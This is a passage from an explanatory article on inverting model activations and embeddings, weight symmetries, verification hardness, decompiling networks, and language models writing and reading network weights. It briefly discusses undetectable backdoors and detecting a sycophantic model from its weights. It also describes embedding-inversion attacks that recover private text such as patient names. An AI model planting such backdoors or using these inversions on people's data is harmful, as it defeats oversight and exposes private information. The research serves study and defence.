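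Quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits to save memory, seems to cause more collisions when applied to activations than to weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of models with up to 70 billion parameters to 4 bits and found no collisions. von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits. This makes sense because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still take finely spaced values, while rounding the activations directly merges nearby ones.

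### Finding the prompt

Knowing that only one prompt fits doesn't reveal which one it is. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching through them all with an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the activations at every position of the prompt, all from the same layer, and it recovers one token at a time:

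1. Start with an empty text.
2. Pick a candidate for the next token, run the model on the text so far plus the candidate, and compare the new activation with the given one at that position.
3. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the candidate. Otherwise try another.
4. Move to the next position and repeat until every position has a token.

This works because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. For a 20-token GPT-2 input, SipIt needs at most 20 × 50,257 tries, or about a million, and in practice it needs far fewer. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding. SipIt lets the unknown token's embedding take any value, uses gradients to move it toward a better match, and tests the nearest real tokens along the way.

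On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on another 100 prompts and also recovered all of them. Their variant, which chooses a token only after the gradient search has finished, recovered 66.9% of prompts, or 97.5% with a longer search that checked more candidates. Most of its mistakes were on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

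SipIt still finds the right token if noise changes each activation by less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates. Larger errors can prevent this kind of recovery. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a different inverter that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean activations but none from activations with carefully calibrated noise. But such noise also spoils the model's predictions. Bell tested 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise, and none gave even moderate privacy while leaving the model moderately useful.

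SipIt can't work from the last token's activation alone, although Bell describes it as doing so. In exact arithmetic, that activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. The gap matters because a verbalizer often receives only one activation.

### An exact round trip that explains little

SipIt can serve as a verbalizer by recovering the prompt from the activations, and the model can serve as the reconstructor by running on that prompt. Activations can therefore be translated into text and back without loss, and the text is in plain English whenever the prompt was.

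But the text SipIt recovers is only the prompt, so it would be the same for every layer and every model. Suppose someone trains a backdoor into a copy of a model and gives both models a prompt containing the trigger. SipIt returns the same prompt from both models' activations, even though only the copy is about to misbehave.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't be why a probe (a small classifier that reads some property from activations) fails. That is right for information about the prompt itself, but injectivity doesn't show that the model computed anything further from it.

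The round trip also fails for activations that no prompt produced, such as those researchers have altered to steer a model. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added heavy noise to the activations of image and language models and could often still recover the input, at least approximately. So a region of activations leads back to one input. This makes recovery of the input robust to noise, but a text that gives only the input doesn't specify which activation in the region it came from, so the reconstructor would return the unaltered one.

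### Recovering a passage from one vector

Text embedding models condense a whole passage into one list of numbers, a vector, so that search systems can find passages with similar meanings. An older paper, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), introduced vec2text, a system trained to recover the passage from the vector. It can't go token by token as SipIt does, so it guesses the whole passage and then improves the guess. At each step it computes the vector of its current guess. A second trained model, the corrector, then writes a new guess from this vector, the target vector, the difference between them and the guessed text.

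| Embedding model and passage length | Procedure | Exact recovery | Similarity of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | first guess only | 0% | 0.91 |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 20 corrections | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 corrections, keeping several guesses at each step | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 32 tokens | same | 60.9% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | same | 8.0% | 0.99 |

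The last column gives the cosine similarity between the target vector and the vector of the recovered text, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity is 0.99 in four of the five rows, while exact recovery in those rows ranges from 8% to 92%. A recovered text can therefore contain errors even when its vector almost perfectly matches the target.

Some errors affect important details. On clinical notes, a type of text it wasn't trained on, vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of patients' full names. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", an error that a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect.

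*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the main results but found that recovery gets worse for passages whose lengths the system didn't see in training. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the retrained system recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, and it did worst on computer code. Health questions may be easier because many begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept only one guess at each step, so these rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023.

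Adding noise can make text harder to recover, but it may not stop an attacker who adjusts for it. Morris and colleagues found an amount of noise that reduced search quality by only 2% but cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Their system did not adjust for the noise. In Bell's work on language-model activations, one kind of noise cut an attacker's success to about a thirteenth, but an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed identified the right prompt every time.

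### Different weights, same function

Rescaling or swapping hidden units, as in the tiny network, changes the weights but not the function. Take another network with two hidden units:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 4x_2)$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $a$, tripling the first unit's incoming weights, halving the second's, adjusting the outgoing weights to match and swapping the units gives another network for the same function:

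$$y = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 - 2x_2) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x_1 + 3x_2)$$

For inputs of 1 and 0, both give 11, but all six weights differ when listed in order. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits, and each unit can have any positive scale. Other parts of a network add further symmetries. For example, language models use a function called softmax to turn a list of scores into probabilities, and Han and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

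These symmetries can make a reconstructor fail if it is trained to match weights. Suppose it is given the description "the output is the distance between the two inputs", and its training data contains the network for $|x_1 - x_2|$ with the two hidden units in each order equally often. Each hidden unit then has incoming weights of (1, −1) half the time and (−1, 1) the other half. For both units, the guess with the smallest average squared error is (0, 0), which produces a network that outputs 0 for every input.

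One way out is to train the reconstructor to match the network's outputs instead of its weights. Another is to convert every network to a canonical form, a standard version that stands for all its reordered and rescaled copies. For example, a program could scale each hidden unit so that its largest incoming weight has size 1, then sort the units by their first incoming weight, largest first. Both versions of the network above would then become

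$$y = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5x_2) + 20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.25x_1 - x_2).$$

A text that gives these numbers preserves the function, and a program can compare it with the canonical form of the original network number by number. But it is hardly any shorter than the full printout. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has about 2 million weights. Leaving out the order of the hidden units saves $\log_2(1000!) \approx 8{,}500$ bits, and fixing the scales saves one number per unit. At 16 bits per weight, these savings total less than a thousandth of the printout. A much shorter text would have to describe the function without listing weights.

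### How far a function determines its weights

Sorting and scaling don't remove all the ambiguity. For example, these two networks with three hidden units compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

For inputs of 3 and −1, both networks give 3. They always agree because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so the difference between them is $x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 + x_2) = 0$. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other, and their canonical forms differ. So networks with different canonical forms can still compute the same function, though matching forms guarantee that they do.

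Researchers call such extra ambiguities hidden symmetries, and some networks don't have any. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, there are ReLU networks whose function determines their weights completely, apart from the order and scaling of neurons. Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick proved in 2023 that networks with this property also exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Neither result shows that training finds such weights. In experiments with randomly initialized networks, Grigsby and colleagues found that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and less common as they get wider.

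When a function does determine the weights, they can sometimes be recovered from outputs alone. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to locate these creases by querying a network and work out the weights from them, up to the order and scaling of the hidden units. For these networks, a complete description of the function would also determine the weights to the same extent.

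### Claims that are hard to check

A short, clear description of a function can be very hard to verify. One example is the claim that no input in some range makes a network's output reach a certain value. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such claims for ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with deciding functional equivalence, no known method does this efficiently in every case, and an efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all of them.

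The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

is 1 if the condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up $k$ such terms for $k$ different conditions, so that its output is $k$ when all of them hold. If the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, a value like one half might satisfy conditions that no combination of true and false could. To prevent this, the network also subtracts $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for every input $a$, which is zero only if $a$ is 0 or 1. The output can now reach $k$ only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the best-known NP-complete problem.

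If the description "the output never reaches $k$" is false, a single input can refute it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. Confirming the description is harder because, although the network is linear and easy to check for a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, $n$ hidden units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. With 300 units, that could be more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe.

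NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so many trained networks may be easier to check than one built from a logic puzzle. Verification programs can prove useful facts about small networks, especially for narrow ranges of inputs. But a builder can deliberately make a network hard to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the builder can even plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

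## Networks written from known programs and read back

A description of a trained network is hard to check, partly because nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a known program, writing weights that carry it out, and testing whether a decompiler, a system that turns weights back into code, recovers the program.

### From a program to weights

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language in which each instruction corresponds to part of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a three-line program as their main example. At each position in a text, it computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. With some of its variables renamed, it looks like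 this:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
share = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", `tokens` is the list of tokens and `indices` is the list of their positions, 0 to 3. The first line compares each token with x and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second compares every pair of positions and selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

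In the compiled network, each token's residual stream has 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, one for each possible token and one for each position. The number for the letter x is 1 if the token is x and 0 otherwise. Tracr reserves the other two, which start at zero, for `is_x` and `share`.

The first line of the program needs no information from other tokens, so it becomes an ordinary hidden layer. One hidden unit is enough in principle. It reads the slot for the letter x and adds the result to the `is_x` slot, both with a weight of 1.

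The other two lines become an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. The head computes a score for every pair of positions, and a softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Since every position has its own slot, Tracr can write the selection from the second line directly into the matrix that produces the scores:

$$W_{QK} = 100\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

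The third row holds the third token's scores, which are 100, 100, 100 and 0. The softmax gives the first three positions a third of the attention weight each, and the fourth position's weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A second matrix, which needs only one non-zero entry, copies the weighted average of `is_x` into the slot for `share`, giving (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A few more of the network's weights handle a marker at the start of the text, which receives the head's attention only when the program selects nothing else.

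Tracr compiles longer programs in the same way. It determines each variable's possible values, translates each operation separately, arranges the pieces into layers and gives every variable its own slots. Anyone who knows what the slots stand for can point to the weights that implement each line of the program. But a person has to write the program first, and Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

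### A decompiler trained on compiled networks

Atkinson objected to training a model to interpret weights because there were too few correct answers to train on. Tracr removes that shortage, at least for compiled networks, because a computer can generate random programs and compile them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used this method to make about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, with programs of 5 to 12 lines.

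The decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper, but it takes weights as input instead of sound. It receives each weight matrix as one long list of numbers, labelled with the matrix's role and its place in the network, and writes the RASP program piece by piece.

On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled and 73% were functionally equivalent to the original, but only 26% were identical to it. In one pair of equivalent programs, one took the absolute value of a variable and the other replaced negative values with zero. The variable was a count, which is never negative, so both programs gave the same result. Thurnherr and Riesen note that two different programs may compile to the same weights, in which case no decompiler could tell which one was the source.

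In the analysis of the data set, two programs counted as the same function if their outputs agreed on 1,000 test inputs. If the 73% comes from the same kind of test, it shows agreement on a sample of inputs, not proof that the programs are equivalent. By that test, about 60% of the programs in a sample of 10,000 matched at least one other, although only about 5% had the same code as another. Some functions are common among random programs, so the decompiler may have got part of its score by guessing them. Guessing a whole program exactly would be much harder, so the 26% is good evidence that the decompiler reads the weights.

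The method is far from useful on real models. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it can decompile, and a person can take several minutes to work out what one of these short RASP programs does. Trained weights are also dense and irregular, unlike compiled weights, which are mostly zeros in regular patterns.

Even a little training can make a source program a less accurate description of its network. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream of a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. They froze all the original weights, trained only the compression matrix, and penalized any change in the layers' outputs. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position in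 the sorted list, while the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single number. The source program still predicted nearly all the answers, but it no longer exactly described the intermediate steps.

### Weights written by a language model

In early November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a working network as numbers in a single reply. They call this weight-space programming, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes using it to steer a real tractor. Astra is a general-purpose model, unlike systems trained specifically to generate weights from text.

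The best-known example is a network that plays a small version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra had the game's rules and source code but couldn't run any code or test the network. The network it wrote scored 517, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million training steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

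That comparison probably makes Astra look better than it should. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute cite another group's well-tuned PPO network that averaged 679 on Breakout, though the two set-ups may differ. Kundu lists 53.1 for Astra's network and 88.9 for the PPO network on Seaquest, another of the MIT group's games.

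Astra seems able to write working networks. Goworek and colleagues asked it for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network from its training data, they also invented mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game. The network written for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, while networks that Astra wrote for them averaged 515 on both.

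Astra's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 of them are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. Many of the weights are very large, up to 1,000, which makes the units work like switches. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x - 1)$$

is 0 when $x$ is zero or negative and 1 when $x$ is at least 0.001, so for whole-number inputs it is simply a test of whether $x$ is positive.

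### Reading the Breakout network back

Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had planned a strategy and then translated it into weights, so they tried to reverse the translation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra the network's weights and the game's rules and source code, and asked each to write a Python program that makes the same moves as the network. They let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced this rule, but another AI agent later checked that neither model had broken it.

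Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network each averaged 502.9 points.

The two programs also describe the same mechanism. Two hidden units track the ball's direction, another four compute which column it will reach after bouncing off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there. The network uses no information about the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, so in this case the text agrees with an independent account of the mechanism as well as with the network's behaviour.

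In a second test, the models were told nothing about the game, not even that it was Breakout. Both still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs on every possible board, and Opus named the ball and the paddle. They also decompiled networks that played much worse, including one that scored 1 point and was made by an older Claude model, and their programs reproduced the networks' mistakes. Guessing a sensible Breakout strategy would not have reproduced those mistakes.

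Like the one-sentence description of the nine-weight network, the Python code preserves the function, at least on the boards tested, but not the exact weights.

### Programs in network form

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested how well language models write neural network weights. Lehmann gave the models the source code for each of 20 unpublished puzzle games, but not the test levels, and asked for a network that could play those levels. When the four strongest models could also design the network's architecture, their networks succeeded in 68% to 90% of attempts.

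In these networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of the networks consisted of logical operations, such as "not" written as $1 - \min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), 1)$ and "and" written as a multiplication. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". Kundu found much the same with Claude Opus 5.5, whose networks for simple control tasks all implemented textbook controllers.

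The models are also better at writing ordinary programs than networks. Under the same limits on computation, their Python programs solved 91% of Lehmann's test attempts, against 79% for their networks. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored about 31. This fits the idea that a model works out a program first and that turning it into weights is a separate skill, which Astra has and Opus 5 mostly lacks.

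Lehmann's data also suggest that language models derive a network's weights from a program. Across nine models and 20 games, a network written in one try solved at least half of the test attempts in 70 cases, and in all of them the same model's Python program did too. The architecture was fixed in 19 of these cases and free in 51. This doesn't prove that the models derive the weights from a program, because any output format harder than Python could produce the same pattern.

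### A task without a short program

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short program. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, as in the game experiments, and Astra had to write it without seeing any of the images. The three networks it wrote averaged 49.6% accuracy. A classifier that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82.0%, and a network of the same shape trained in the usual way got 96.7%.

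Astra's networks detected strokes, loops and patches of ink and compared them with a few hand-designed versions of each digit. They recognized 74% to 86% of the zeros and ones but only 17% to 23% of the nines. Guessing would get 10% right, so Astra turned a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. It did equally well, with 49.4% accuracy, when asked for a network to read digits rotated by a quarter turn.

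The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other two methods used 60,000 training images and Astra used none. A person who had to describe every digit in advance might not do very well either. Astra's poor result could therefore be due to the lack of a short program or the lack of data.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, come closer to separating them. They let Claude revise its networks 30 to 50 times and see the score after each attempt. On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting, every network written by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on new examples. On four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, accuracy stopped improving well below 100%, and on one of them the networks did no better than always giving the most common answer.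 The film-review network relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". Feedback on examples apparently wasn't enough to make up for the missing algorithm, though Claude still couldn't fit the weights to data as training does.

Their network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how short the recipe can be when an algorithm exists. It repeats one step 1,000 times:

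$$(A, B) \to (|A - B|,\ \min(A, B))$$

Starting from 12 and 8, the pairs are (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0). The pair then stops changing, and the answer is 4. Each step takes three ReLU units, and the first number in the new pair is the same distance that the nine-weight network computes.

### Rebuilding a network from a paragraph

Mehta and colleagues also tested translating a network into ordinary English and back. Claude described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session then tried to rebuild it from only the task and this description. The rebuilt networks for the 13 algorithmic tasks all scored 100% again, and those for the language tasks lost about 1.4 percentage points on average.

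These scores alone are weak evidence, because a session that knows the task could write a good network without any description. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the session knew the task but had no description. On the algorithmic tasks, networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, and those built without one had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the correlation between the original network's predictions and the rebuilt network's was 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without. So the descriptions carried some, but not all, of the information about the particular network.

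The most ambitious test used a model of the visual cortex. Over 600 rounds of revision, AI agents wrote a program that computes 9,996 features of an image, such as the strength of edges at different angles and how sharply contours bend. A standard statistical procedure then learned to predict recorded brain responses from these features, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.488 with them. New AI sessions given only a 185-word summary of the program built versions that reached 0.451, about 92% of the original score.

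That is impressive for a program of 865 lines, but the text only had to describe the features, because the statistical procedure could relearn from the brain data how to combine them. Many of the features are also standard in the field, so the text can name one in a couple of words, such as "Gabor filter", and the session can supply the formula. A short description can work this well only if the reader already knows most of what is in the network, which may not be true for a trained network.

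### Whether training produces programs too

In all these cases, a short program existed before the weights did. The successful round trips show that a network can have a complete, readable description and that a decompiler can find it from the weights, but not that trained networks have such descriptions. Lindner and colleagues similarly say that success on compiled networks is only "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

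There are clear signs that trained networks differ from those written from programs. Goworek and colleagues compared Astra's Breakout network with one trained by PPO. Astra had set 4% of the weights, typically to around 10, while training had set nearly all of them, typically to around 0.08. This alone is limited evidence about whether the trained network contains a program, since one could be present in a messier form, and rescaling can change the size of weights without changing the function the network computes.

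Lehmann's experiments give better evidence because the trained and written networks also compute different functions. A network trained on all of the levels, including the test levels, solved 90% of the test attempts. When Lehmann changed the colours, its success rate fell to 26%, while the networks that Astra had written for the same architecture did as well as before. A short description of a written network could therefore correctly include the statement that the choice of colours doesn't matter. That would be false of the trained network, whose description would have to explain what each colour does.

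Researchers have recovered programs from some trained networks. Liao worked with small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update a list of activations as they go. The method searches for the simplest network that can learn a task and uses symmetries to rewrite its weights in a simpler form. It then looks for activations that fall into a regular grid and replaces them with whole numbers or bits. Finally, it searches for formulas that connect these values and writes them in Python. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program added numbers by carrying, as children learn to do at school.

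The decompiler recovered a program from 32 of 62 networks. All 62 tasks were algorithmic, and each network had learned its task well enough to get every example right in at least one test batch. So in the other 30 cases, either the network used a messier method than the obvious program or the decompiler failed to find the program the network had learned.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did the same for small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first proved that a transformer can be rewritten exactly as a program in a variant of RASP if one normalization step in each layer can be replaced by a simpler linear one. The exact program for a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a text has 16,201,616 lines.

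They then remove every part that has little effect on the output, which shrinks the same program to three lines. The short version is only approximate. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes exactly the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of test inputs.

The researchers expected this to work only for networks that had learned a general method, so they trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether the networks could handle inputs of up to 150. The formal languages in the table are sets of strings that follow precise rules, such as balanced brackets.

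| Type of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Programs recovered | Networks that didn't | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce a short program, and it suggests when to expect one. But for each task the researchers kept the network that generalized best, so the success rate for typical networks may well be lower.

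Huang and colleagues argue that where decompilation fails, there is probably no short program to find. That may be true of many failures, but probably not all. Their method recovered programs for recognizing brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for three because the simpler normalization step didn't work in that network. The network for depth three probably has a short program too.

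They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. In one promising case, their method recovered a program from a transformer trained to copy strings. The program finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came after it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

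## Language models reading trained weights as printed numbers

The decompilers that have recovered programs from trained networks use methods designed for one kind of network. A less specialized approach is to print a network's weights and ask a general-purpose language model what the network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* with GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrote the Breakout network. Astra is the verbalizer, but nobody turns its text back into weights. Instead, the researchers compare its answer with what they trained each network to do.

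### The MIT experiments

| Networks | Weights in each | What Astra could use | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four game players | 17,253 | Printed weights | Which game? | 4 of 4 |
| Three image generators | 23,824 | Printed weights | Which shape? | 3 of 3 |
| Three character-level language models | 7.2 million | Python | Which language? | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Same | 7.2 million | Python | Which heads copy earlier text? | Exactly right for all three |
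| Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | Which one is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 attempts |
| Three such pairs | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | Same | 3 of 3 |

The game networks play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, for the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The researchers told Astra what each input stands for but didn't give it a list of games. Astra was 99% confident about Breakout and drew the Pac-Man maze from the weights.

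The image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. One makes circles, one makes squares and one makes triangles. Astra named all three shapes but drew them as outlines, although the models produce filled shapes.

The language models were trained on Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters. Takehi and colleagues removed the first and last parts of each model so that the remaining weights did not show which character was which. Astra found the copying heads (induction heads) by multiplying weight matrices together. Interpretability researchers had published this method years earlier, but nobody had mentioned it to Astra.

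A sycophantic model agrees with the user's suggested answer even when that answer is wrong. Astra couldn't identify the sycophantic Gemma from its weights, but it succeeded once it was given the attention patterns of each model's heads on texts that Astra chose.

Some of these results are much stronger than others. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra was only 48% to 62% confident about the languages, and that guessing would get all three choices between two models right one time in eight. Maier finds the result on copying heads more convincing, because Astra's list exactly matched measurements of the running models. Takehi and colleagues call their results early. They released every prompt, reply and piece of code, so their work is unusually easy to check.

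The experiments also test different skills. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra read printed numbers without tools only for the game players, the image generators and a simulated car's controller, which it repaired. For every language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as a human researcher would.

### What the first layer gives away

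Goworek and colleagues repeated the tests that used only printed weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 runs. Astra named the right shape in 9 of 9 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The answers must have depended on the positions of the numbers, because shuffling leaves the prompt, the architecture and the set of values in each matrix unchanged.

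Results from weaker models show why this control is necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it also got 4 of 14 right with shuffled weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled game networks, typically with 80% confidence. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, had a much smaller model read one of the game networks successfully. In Goworek and colleagues' larger test, the same model did better with real weights (50 of 132 runs correct) than with shuffled weights (17 of 116), but it was still wrong in most runs.

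Passing the shuffling test doesn't require following the network's computation. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, got nearly the same information from three lines of Python. For each grid cell and each kind of object, the code combines the weights from that input to the 32 units of the first hidden layer:

$$n_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{ij}^2}$$

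A heatmap of these values shows a paddle along the bottom row in Breakout and the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man. These patterns come from training, because each change to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. If the agent never visits a cell, the agent input for that cell is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values. The first-layer weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared. With 500 inputs and 32 units, the first layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, so it also makes up most of the printout.

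Goedecke concludes that a good human researcher could do the same, while granting that no person could compute the heatmap mentally. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) describes a related ability. Given the colour values of a picture's pixels printed as one long list, without its width or height or any mention that it was a picture, Astra guessed that it was the jack of spades. The picture came from Wikipedia, so familiarity may have helped. But if Astra can find rows and columns in a list of numbers, it may well recognize a paddle or a maze in printed weights the same way.

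To find out whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they chose. Astra couldn't have seen these networks before, and it read each one three times.

In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player hits one by standing on it and choosing the action that does nothing in other games. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network with less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and the hitting action as one to avoid.

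The second game is a reversed Space Invaders in which the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, and an "up" action that has no effect. It never identified the hazards as the ship's shots, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs.

The third is a shooting game in which the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down. In one run Astra worked this out, reasoning that "up" and "down" must do something if the player never leaves the row. In the other two it described the targets as things to catch. It did not notice in any of the three runs that missed shots wrap around the screen and can hit the player.

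Someone who relied on Astra's description of Whac-A-Mole would wrongly predict what the network does. Even the correct name of the game wouldn't help much, because a Breakout network can play well or terribly.

### Networks without a map

Kundu removed the layout altogether by testing networks that play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, where neighbouring bytes need not correspond to neighbouring places on the screen. All the networks have the same inputs and the same 18 actions. Without tools or a list of games, Claude Opus 5.5 named Pong and Freeway in 5 of 5 attempts, Breakout in 4 of 5 and Ms. Pac-Man in none.

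Claude correctly picked out the bytes with unusually large weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then matched them to published lists of what each byte holds, which it remembered from training. It also found the important bytes in the Ms. Pac-Man network but couldn't recall a list that fitted them. So Claude read the weights, but its answer for these games also depended on what it already knew about the console.

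Kundu used two controls to test for other kinds of mistake. The first included untrained networks. Claude recognized all ten as untrained across the reading experiments, so it doesn't find a task in just any set of numbers. The second reordered the hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. Claude read a reordered copy of each of the four Atari networks twice and named the right game in 6 of the 8 attempts. Both failures were again on Ms. Pac-Man. This rules out an answer that depends on the order of the units, but Kundu considers the control nearly trivial for this reader. The sum in Goedecke's formula, for example, is the same for any order of the 32 units.

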